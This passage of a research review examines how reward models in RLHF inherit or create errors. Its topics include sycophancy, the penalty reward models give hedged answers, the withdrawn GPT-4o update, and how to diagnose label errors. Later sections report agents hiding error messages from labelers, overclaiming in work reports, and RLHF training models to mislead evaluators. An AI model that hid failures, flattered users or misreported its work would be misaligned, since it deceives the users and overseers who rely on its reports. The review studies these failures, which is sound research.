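Shapira and colleagues tested their account on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

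For all three reward models, the agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and the corrective responses did on the rest. The amplification formula applies to each prompt separately, so a good reward on one prompt doesn't cancel a bad one on another.

A second test applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on prompts where it favored correction. That language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

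These tests support the claim that a tilt in the reward changes behavior in the predicted direction. But they measure reward models, not labelers, so they don't show that the tilt came from labelers who favor agreement. The original labels may have included too few prompts with false beliefs, which would make the tilt a coverage error. The tilt may also reflect style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to support the user may have produced more encouraging or less hedged answers, and they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. To test the link to labelers, researchers would need many choices from the people whose labels trained the reward model, each between an agreeing and a correcting response to the same prompt. If those choices showed a bias, developers could still adjust the learned reward, and Shapira and colleagues derive one such correction.

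### Noise and direction when the true reward is known

Researchers can separate different kinds of reward error more cleanly on tasks whose answers a program can check, because they know the true reward and can corrupt it as they like. These experiments involve no human labelers, but they show how a policy responds to each kind of error.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) study an imperfect checker that marks each answer as right or wrong. They define J as the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. In their model of training, any positive J eventually leads to correct answers, and more checker errors only slow this down. If J is negative, training converges on wrong answers. When they used such a checker to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code, the model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative,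 as predicted.

Random errors can do little harm when J is positive. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming problems and sometimes inverted every test result for a group of attempts at one problem. When they did this up to 20 percent of the time, the final score stayed within about one percentage point of the 89 percent reached with correct rewards. At 30 percent it was two points lower, and from 40 percent it dropped substantially. However, they redrew the errors each time a problem came up, so the reward for a given problem was usually right. They note that this doesn't model a checker with persistent blind spots, which is the case that matches systematic label error.

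*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) examines errors that do persist. In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own answers. One common method samples many answers to a question and rewards every answer that matches the most common one. If the most common answer is correct, so are all the rewards, but if it is wrong, the method rewards that mistake and gives the correct answer nothing. In Rad and colleagues' terms, J is 1 on the first kind of question and negative on the second. A checker that is good on average can therefore train the model toward wrong answers on particular questions, and the more often the model repeats its mistake, the more answers receive a false reward.

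Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems with known answers. They started from correct rewards and independently varied the amount of error, its direction, and how closely the rewards followed the model's own predictions. More error slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough error made training collapse. This result is less favorable than Rad and colleagues' theory, which considers training without a time limit. With the amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. A false reward pushes the model toward a wrong answer, whereas a missing reward weakens the push toward a correct one. Tying rewards to the model's predictions helped when those predictions were right and hurt when they were wrong.

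They then took the ordinary self-rewarding method and used the known answers to repair some of its rewards during training.

| Rewards repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of rewards for wrong answers | 66.6% |
| 30% of rewards for wrong answers | 75.4% |
| 50% of rewards for wrong answers | 83.1% |
| All rewards for wrong answers | 96.0% |
| All missing rewards for correct answers | 74.8% |

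Removing 30 percent of the false rewards helped about as much as restoring all the missing ones. This difference is probably due in part to the number of errors. When the most common answer is wrong, at least as many answers receive a false reward as miss a deserved one, and usually more do. The experiment that held the amount of error constant is therefore better evidence that the direction of the error also matters.

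### Is there a true preference to get wrong?

Calling a label wrong assumes a standard to judge it by, such as the correct answer in arithmetic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that for many of the judgments collected for RLHF, there may be no preference to serve as that standard. They draw on a long line of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers, because they had no opinion but answered anyway. In other cases people form a preference on the spot, from whatever the wording of the question brings to mind.

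Ghafouri and colleagues find similar behavior in preference data. One participant in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical content at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference and 14 a preference formed on the spot. These classifications are interpretive, and they cover only inconsistent cases, so we can't infer from them how often labels in general reflect no real preference.

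In an experiment by Wu, fifty people each chose between pairs of AI responses. On some trials, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They missed 91 percent of these swaps. This also suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but doesn't prove it, because participants could no longer see the two responses side by side and may have misremembered which one they chose.

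Labelers with no preference between two answers can make the labels systematically wrong if they rely on a cue such as tone, whereas choosing at random only adds noise. Suppose half the labelers in our example have no preference and choose at random, while the others choose the correct answer 90 percent of the time. The correct answer still wins 70 percent of comparisons. Now suppose 62.5 percent of labelers have no preference and choose the confident but incorrect answer 90 percent of the time, while the rest judge as before. The correct answer then wins only 40 percent of comparisons.

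Ghafouri and colleagues find evidence of such a direction in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with that person's ratings overall. The less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. They report that removing the less consistent annotators changes whether the majority considers a prompt harmful in 18.6 percent of cases.

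That figure may combine two separate counts. Their appendix describes a simulation that draws five annotators at a time. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a dataset of 150 prompts, so 17 would be 11 percent, and the two counts together, 28 prompts, would be 18.7 percent. Even 11 percent would be a substantial effect for a safety dataset, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way improves reward models.

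When there is no agreed true reward, the gap between it and the reward implied by the labels has no definite value, so we can call a label wrong only by a stated standard. The designers can set one, such as requiring factual answers to be correct, and labels can be systematically wrong by that standard even if the labelers never had a settled preference. Different designers may choose different standards for how cautious an answer about a political figure should be, and the same labels may be biased by one standard but not by another.

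Some errors can be identified with less agreement than that. People who disagree about which prompts are harmful can still agree that a rating shouldn't depend on an irrelevant change of wording. One PluriHarms annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems, which differed mainly in their technical phrasing. At least one of those scores is wrong by any standard that treats the requests as equivalent. If wording shifts many people's ratings in the same direction, researchers can measure the shift by comparing ratings of the two versions, without knowing the correct rating. They also don't need the true reward to use the amplification formula, which predicts whether a policy will agree with users more often. People can then debate whether that is bad.

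An annotator can be consistent and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating questions won't reveal an annotator who misunderstands "helpful" in the same way every time. For example, an annotator who always prefers the more confident answer would pass such a test.

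## Do labelers and reward models favor confident answers?

The labelers who favor a confident tone have so far been hypothetical. Real labelers may have the same bias, but it need not carry over to reward models, or from reward models to the systems that developers train with them, so we have to look at each separately.

### Labelers

People are worse at spotting mistakes in assertive text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative, as if they knew the topic well, or cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The instructions might have changed how many errors the responses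 actually contained, so the researchers also checked a sample of 300 for each type of error themselves.

The crowdworkers overlooked many factual errors, more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in responses written without tone instructions, although the researchers found fewer. This suggests that the crowdworkers were making mistakes and not just expressing a preference, but it relies on the researchers' own checks, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

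It is less clear how much assertiveness affects overall preference. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good responses may simply seem more assertive. The cautious instruction, which asked for "defensive" responses, also raised the share of refusals from 3.5 to 24 percent. The researchers left refusals out of the main comparison, but some of the remaining cautious responses may have been evasive as well as hedged.

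In preference data, texts that express doubt are chosen slightly less often, and texts that express certainty have no advantage over plain ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets, one of them synthetic, for "strengtheners" such as "I'm certain" and "weakeners" such as "maybe". Weakeners appeared in 4.47 percent of chosen texts and 5.02 percent of rejected ones, and strengtheners in 2.72 percent of chosen texts and 2.95 percent of rejected ones. In direct comparisons, plain texts won 9 percent more often than texts with strengtheners. Texts with weakeners won 9 percent less often than plain texts and 8 percent less often than texts with strengtheners.

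Another of their experiments suggests why answers that express certainty aren't favored over plain ones. Twenty-five people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on nearly 90 percent of the answers that began with a strengthener and nearly 90 percent of the plain ones. When the answer began with a weakener, they chose to look it up about 90 percent of the time. A plain statement already sounds confident, so the confident answers in our example don't need to be emphatic.

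The penalty on doubt could also arise without any bias against hedging, because hedged answers are wrong more often. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models express uncertainty, 64 percent of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40 percent of unhedged ones. Suppose labelers judged such answers only by correctness and flipped a coin when both were right or both were wrong. If the two answers in each pair were independent, the hedged one would win only 38 percent of the time, which is a larger penalty than the one in the preference data. To show a bias, researchers have to compare answers that are equally correct, and Zhou and colleagues' counts do not separate answers by correctness.

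More recent evidence shows that the penalty varies by dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to summarize the differences between paired responses as 32 features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
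|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

The PRISM result probably reflects its subject matter, since participants often discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion. A labeler may want a balanced answer about abortion but a definite one about a broken dishwasher. The HH-RLHF feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting the question, and an assistant that dodges a question it could answer deserves a lower score. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these labels may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, rather than just to stop dodging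 questions. They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, so their results don't show how labelers weigh confidence against correctness.

A labeler who can't check an answer has reason to treat a hedge as a warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what an AI partner told them. When the researchers hedged every wrong statement and no correct ones, acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59 to 34 percent, while acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed. In another condition the system decided when to hedge, and 69 percent of its hedges fell on wrong statements. People accepted 49 percent of the correct statements it hedged, against 87 percent without the hedge. The differences in this second condition were not statistically significant, but they illustrate how treating hedges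 as warnings can help people on average and still lead them to reject a correct answer.

Labelers can also be AI systems with explicit rules about hedging. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) has an AI judge rate whether a text's confidence matches its correctness. Its rubric puts correct, confident answers in the same category as answers that express their uncertainty precisely. A reward model trained on labels from a judge that follows this rubric may reward hedging quite differently from one trained on crowdworkers' labels.

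None of these studies measured how often labelers choose a wrong, confident answer over a correct, hedged one. The human studies make a bias toward confident answers plausible, especially when mistakes are hard to check, but they don't show that it is strong enough to make labelers prefer the wrong answer, as we assumed in our example.

### Reward models

Researchers can test reward models on this comparison, because a reward model will score any pair of responses they write. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models this way, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They took multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks and wrote each answer in a direct form, beginning "The answer is", and a hedged form, beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Since the answer stayed the same, any difference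 between the two scores came from the hedge.

They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four kinds of answer in this order, from best to worst:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

By this standard, a reward model may slightly penalize a correct answer for hedging, but it should never score a wrong answer higher as a result. The table shows results on GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of a grade-school math dataset. Each cell gives the original reward model's result first, then its result after the researchers removed a direction associated with uncertainty, using a method described below.

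| Reward model | Correct, hedged answer beats wrong, direct one | Wrong, hedged answer beats wrong, direct one |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.0% → 50.8% | 26.7% → 46.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% → 58.6% | 1.8% → 52.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% → 78.1% | 3.3% → 65.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% → 68.2% | 5.6% → 57.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% → 68.1% | 0.7% → 60.2% |

Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, originally preferred the correct, hedged answer only 26.5 percent of the time. Across all five models and four benchmarks, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6 percent of the time.

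The DeBERTa model also appears in Zhou and colleagues' study, where it seemed to penalize doubt much more heavily. They had it score openings such as "I think it's" in reply to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty (strengtheners) 0.82, and those expressing doubt (weakeners) −1.86. If we read these scores as Bradley–Terry rewards, labelers would choose the plain opening over the weakened one 99.7 percent of the time. The labels in the model's training datasets don't show a preference nearly that strong. With complete answers, Fein and colleagues found that the same model preferred the direct version of a correct answer 64 to 79 percent of the time on questions it could answer, and only 49 to 61 percent on questions it couldn't. Openings with no answer after them are unusual inputs, so Zhou and colleagues' figures may largely reflect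 extrapolation.

### How the uncertainty direction is removed

A reward model turns each text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which its final layer computes the score. To find the part of the hidden state that corresponds to hedging, Fein and colleagues ran the model on hundreds of answers in both forms. They averaged the hidden states of the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the direct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. For any new text with hidden state h, they compute

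h_new = h − α(p · h)p

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove. With α at 1, the setting they used for hedging, all of it goes. The final layer then scores h_new in place of h, so the method needs no new preference labels and no retraining.

A case with two numbers shows the effect. Suppose the first number in the hidden state is 1 for hedged answers and 0 for direct ones, the second is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the final layer computes

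score = −2 × first + 1 × second

The correct, hedged answer has the hidden state (1, 1) and scores −1. The wrong, direct answer has the hidden state (0, 0) and scores higher, at 0. Here p is (1, 0), and removing it changes the correct answer's hidden state to (0, 1). This raises the correct answer's score to 1, above the wrong answer's 0.

In a real network, the direction may also carry useful information. Removing it seems to do little harm to ordinary comparisons, since average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, was 70.1 percent both before and after. But a related experiment found clear harm from full removal. Fein and colleagues adapted a test from Leng and colleagues' work on reward calibration. They appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward model preferred high confidence when it ranked the answers correctly.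 For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness fell from 0.35 to 0.13 when they fully removed the directions for the three confidence levels, but stayed at 0.35 when they removed half of each component. Full removal therefore discarded a justified part of this model's response to stated confidence along with the bias.

### Three explanations for the penalty

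The removal's success doesn't establish where the penalty came from. A direction in the hidden state can encode a preference that the reward model learned from its labelers, extrapolated from too little data, or inherited from the language model it was built on. Only the first is a systematic label error. The other two are differences between the learned reward and the label-implied reward.

The evidence for label error comes from the human studies above, in which labelers overlooked errors in assertive text and, in some datasets, chose uncertain responses less often. But most of those labelers did not label the training data for the five reward models. The penalty for hedging also looks much larger in the reward models than in Zhou and colleagues' datasets, though the two are hard to compare because ordinary preference pairs differ in many other ways that can hide the effect of a hedge.

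Missing coverage is plausible because hedges are rare. In Zhou and colleagues' datasets, weakeners appear in about 4.7 percent of texts. Suppose, as in *Wrong with Confidence*, that 36 percent of hedged answers are correct and 40 percent of unhedged ones are wrong. If the two responses in a pair are independent, about 1.3 percent of pairs compare a correct, hedged answer with a wrong, unhedged one. That makes about 390 pairs in a dataset of 30,000, just over the 385 we needed earlier to estimate a single preference share to within five points. The real number is probably much lower, because many prompts aren't factual questions and two answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. A reward model could therefore learn from the many other pairs that hedged answers tend to lose, and penalize correct hedged answers too, even if the labelers judged every pair well.

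*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that pretraining influences how reward models score answers. The researchers had reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "success". The researchers then trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training but never closed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to largely overcome it, and reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the others with that much data.

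Christian and colleagues did not test hedging, and their result may depend on coverage. Preference datasets probably contain few one-word answers to such questions, so the base model, rather than the labels, largely determines the scores for those answers.

Fein and colleagues did not try to trace the cause, but their results provide some indirect evidence on the role of pretraining. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models, and their average penalties are similar, at 23 to 31 points. Two of the five models, Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B, come from different developers but share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for AllenAI-Llama-8B. The base model therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the developers' data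 or training methods must matter. These comparisons don't show whether the difference came from the labelers' judgments or the kinds of pairs they saw.

To separate the explanations, researchers would first need to show the original labelers, or others from the same pool, the pairs on which the reward model fails. If most labelers also chose the wrong, direct answer, the labels would be at fault, but if most chose the correct, hedged one, the reward model's scores would conflict with its own labelers' judgments. The researchers could then add many such pairs, labeled by the same people, and retrain. The penalty should shrink if missing coverage caused it and remain if the labelers did. Finally, they could repeat Christian and colleagues' experiment with hedged and direct answers in place of single words. If identical labels produced different penalties on different base models, pretraining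 would be part of the cause. None of the studies discussed here ran these tests for hedging, so the cause of the penalty in current reward models remains unknown.

### Trained systems

Zhou and colleagues also compared language models at successive stages of training, asking them to include an expression of certainty or doubt in their answers. The original GPT-3 model and a version fine-tuned on instructions used more weakeners than strengtheners. A later version trained with RLHF used more strengtheners, and Llama 2 models showed a similar reversal. This is further evidence against pretraining as the only cause, since the base models expressed doubt more often than certainty.

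The prompts may explain why RLHF increased the use of strengtheners even though labelers gave them no bonus. Without a request to express certainty, only about 5 percent of answers contained any marker. If the reward ranks plain statements first, strengtheners second and weakeners last, as the DeBERTa model's scores did, a system will use plain statements when it can and strengtheners when it has to choose a marker. However, the developers of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used their own reward models, and the RLHF versions may differ from the earlier ones in other ways. The same difficulty applies to Hosking and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, and they call this evidence preliminary.

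Language models still rarely signal which of their answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones, a difference too small to be of much use to a reader. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies with similar results, including one in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of the quality of their explanations.

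A biased reward is only one possible reason. A model may also have no internal sign that it is wrong, in which case it can't hedge selectively, however its developers reward it. That explanation is less convincing when the question itself lacks necessary information, such as which person or place it refers to. The models answered such questions wrongly 52 percent of the time, yet only 5.7 percent of the answers stated an assumption or pointed out what was missing. To learn how much of this behavior comes from RLHF, we would need to train the same model with different rewards. RLHF may also make wrong answers more persuasive to the people who evaluate them, as Wen and colleagues found in a study we discuss under the hard cases.

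### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. The case concerns agreement rather than confidence, but it shows how user approval can mislead a developer in ordinary conversations, where feedback is plentiful.

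OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

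OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard against this error because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the update had added to training. If users approve of flattery when they rate single replies, both the reward and the trial will favor a flattering model, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked it.

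OpenAI's account shows that users in the trial responded well to the sycophantic model, even though the company's published guidelines for model behavior explicitly discourage sycophancy. By the standard of those guidelines, the users' ratings contained a systematic error on familiar kinds of conversation.

The account is much weaker evidence about what caused the change in behavior. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the user ratings. It also publishes no figures for how strongly the ratings favored agreement or how much weight they had. Some of the error could have come from OpenAI's choice of how to combine the ratings with its other signals, because the harm from a modest bias in the ratings could depend on their weight.

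## Cases that are hard to classify

Experiments could determine what causes the penalty for hedging. Other errors would be hard to classify even with every experiment available, because missing coverage and wrong labels can combine and it isn't always clear what counts as the same input or the same labelers. A test using two hypothetical changes resolves most of these cases and shows where the classification depends on a choice.

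### Two hypothetical changes to the labels

Take an input that the reward model scores wrongly. Imagine that the developers change the labeled data in one of two ways and retrain the model:

- Extension: the same labelers judge unlimited inputs like this one. If the error vanishes, coverage was missing.
- Correction: someone relabels the inputs already in the dataset by the true reward. If the error vanishes, the labels were wrong.

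| Extension removes the error | Correction removes the error | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Missing coverage |
| No | Yes | Wrong labels |
| Yes | Yes | The error needed both causes, so removing either is enough |
| No | No | Both causes are present and each is enough by itself, or the cause lies elsewhere |

Extension makes the learned reward match the label-implied reward at this input, which fixes the error only if the labelers would judge the input correctly. Correction adds no new inputs, so the reward model has to generalize from true labels on the old inputs to the right score for this one. If neither works alone, the developers could collect true labels on inputs like this one. If the error remains even then, it has some other cause, such as a reward model too inflexible to fit the labels.

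*Outer vs inner misalignment* similarly distinguishes failures of trained AI systems caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by how a system generalizes from its training rewards.

### Two features that always occur together

Reward learning can go wrong even when the labels are correct and plentiful, if two features always occur together in the labeled data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they generated 324 runs, ranging from expert to random behavior, and labeled all 52,326 pairs by the true reward. They trained a reward model on these labels, trained a policy on the reward model, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

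| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, so the error was in the reward rather than in the search for a good policy.

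In the feeding task, the robot should bring a spoon to the patient's mouth. Nearly all labeled runs took place in front of the face, where moving the spoon toward the back of the head also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head higher than feeding the patient.

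Correcting the labels would change nothing here, because they already follow the true reward. Extending the data would add runs with the spoon behind the head, and the low scores for those runs would separate direction from closeness. This is therefore a case of missing coverage: each feature is common in the data, but one combination of them is almost absent. The UltraFeedback experiment described earlier is a milder case of the same problem, since truthfulness and instruction-following sometimes diverged there.

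Collecting more data from the same source is a weaker change than extension. When Tien and colleagues went from 780 comparisons to 52,326, the success rate rose from 5.7 to 60.3 percent on feeding, but only from 4 to 10 percent on reaching. They also tried something closer to extension. In each of 50 rounds, they labeled ten runs from the current policy by the true reward and updated both the reward model and the policy, but performance stayed poor.

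That result doesn't refute the verdict, because 500 new runs are far from unlimited. But missing coverage may not have caused all of the error. In the scratching task, the reward model received every measurement it needed to recognize a scratch, yet the policy succeeded only after the researchers added a signal that directly indicated a scratch. A reward model that can't learn the relevant feature may stay wrong even after its training data is extended and its labels are corrected.

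### Labelers who see only part of the work

Labelers often judge work they haven't fully seen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes an agent that installs software while the labelers read only its log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may have skipped it, or may have tried to install it and failed.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a working installation is worth 1 point, a skipped one 0, and a failed one −5, and that half of all attempts fail. When a log contains no message, labelers think there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, so they value the log at −0.5.

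| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |
| Attempts it and shows errors | −2 | −2 |
| Attempts it and hides errors | −2 | +0.25 |

The agent should skip the installation, but the labels favor attempting it and hiding the errors. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always produces the same log, RLHF with unlimited comparisons recovers the value as it appears to the labelers. Compared with an optimal policy, a suboptimal policy that results from optimizing this apparent value makes labelers overestimate it more, gives up real value to avoid being underestimated, or does both. An agent might give up value this way by printing long logs that the labelers would rather not read.

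Whether a silent failure counts as covered depends on whose view defines the input. Labelers have judged many logs with no message, so the input is familiar to them, but they have never judged a run in which they could see the hidden failure. We define the input by what labelers see, because the test leaves the labelers and their view unchanged. Extension then fails, since more judgments of the same logs only confirm the value of +0.25. Correction by someone who knows what happened removes the error, provided the reward model receives enough of the run. We therefore classify the error as wrong labels. Showing labelers the hidden steps may well help, but that changes how they judge instead of adding more of the same judgments.

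A reward model can also fail because its inputs leave out information it needs. When Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task, success fell from 97.3 to 4 percent, although the labels were still correct. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Neither extending the data's coverage nor correcting its labels can help a reward model that receives identical inputs for good and bad runs.

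*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this limit with a language model that judges a simulated customer-support agent. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. Four of the six types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. When given only the request and the reply, the judge flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When given every step and instructed to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 such faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions contributed to this result, since the gap between its flag rates on faulty and matching correct runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points when it was given every step but instructed to judge only the reply.

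A partial view can also leave part of the reward undetermined. In the example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Comparing logs therefore reveals only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the labelers think each is. Even developers who knew exactly what the labelers believed couldn't work out the two values separately. As with missing coverage, the labels fit many different rewards, but here more labels from the same view don't narrow them down.

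Current agents often give labelers reports that don't match the work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final report or didn't mention the unopened files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all findings. The page still requested 100 results at a time. A labeler who read only the report would probably have approved the work.

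Neither study shows why the agents overclaim. Labelers may have approved false reports, which would make the labels wrong. Or the labels may have been right, but nearly all the reports of finished work in the labeled data were true, so a reward model could not learn from the data whether to reward the claim or the work. The error would then come from missing coverage, as in the feeding task.

### Experts and lay users with different aims

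Labels can be right for the people who gave them and wrong for the people who later use the system. The medical experts imagined by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar ask about niche topics and like answers full of jargon. Suppose 80 percent of experts and 30 percent of lay users prefer such answers. If experts supply 90 percent of the labels on niche questions, 75 percent of those labels favor jargon. But if four in five users of the finished system are lay people, only 40 percent of its users prefer jargon.

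Extension fails if the same people keep choosing which questions to ask, because the share stays at 75 percent. Correction also fails, at least if the true reward for an answer is how well it serves the person who asked, because the experts' labels were already right by that standard. The problem is that the labelers' tastes influenced which questions they judged, which violates unconfoundedness.

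If the developers record who asked each question, the diagnosis changes to missing coverage. A niche question from a lay user is then a separate kind of input with very few labels, and having lay users judge many answers to niche questions removes the error. Without those labels, recording the user's group helps little, as the HH-RLHF experiment showed.

Developers could instead assign each question to labelers drawn at random from all users. The labels would then show that 40 percent of users prefer jargon, and a single reward fitted to them would favor plain answers for everyone. This reward would correctly reflect the average preference but serve experts badly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat such disagreement as a separate problem because it remains even when people's tastes are unrelated to the questions they judge.

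### Wrong answers that labelers find convincing

Training can move a system toward wrong answers that were rare in the original data and that the reward model overrates. If people then label these answers, the new labels restore coverage, but the labelers may overrate the answers too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems from the APPS dataset. For question answering, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had checked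 programs with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 people to judge answers, with the passage available and three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The table shows how often they approved outputs and how often they approved wrong ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
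|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The headline increases of 24.1 percent on QuALITY and 18.3 percent on APPS are the percentage-point differences in the first and last rows. Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. On QuALITY, evaluators rejected most wrong answers before RLHF and accepted most of them afterward. More labels from the same evaluators would therefore have made the developers more confident in wrong verdicts on many of these answers.

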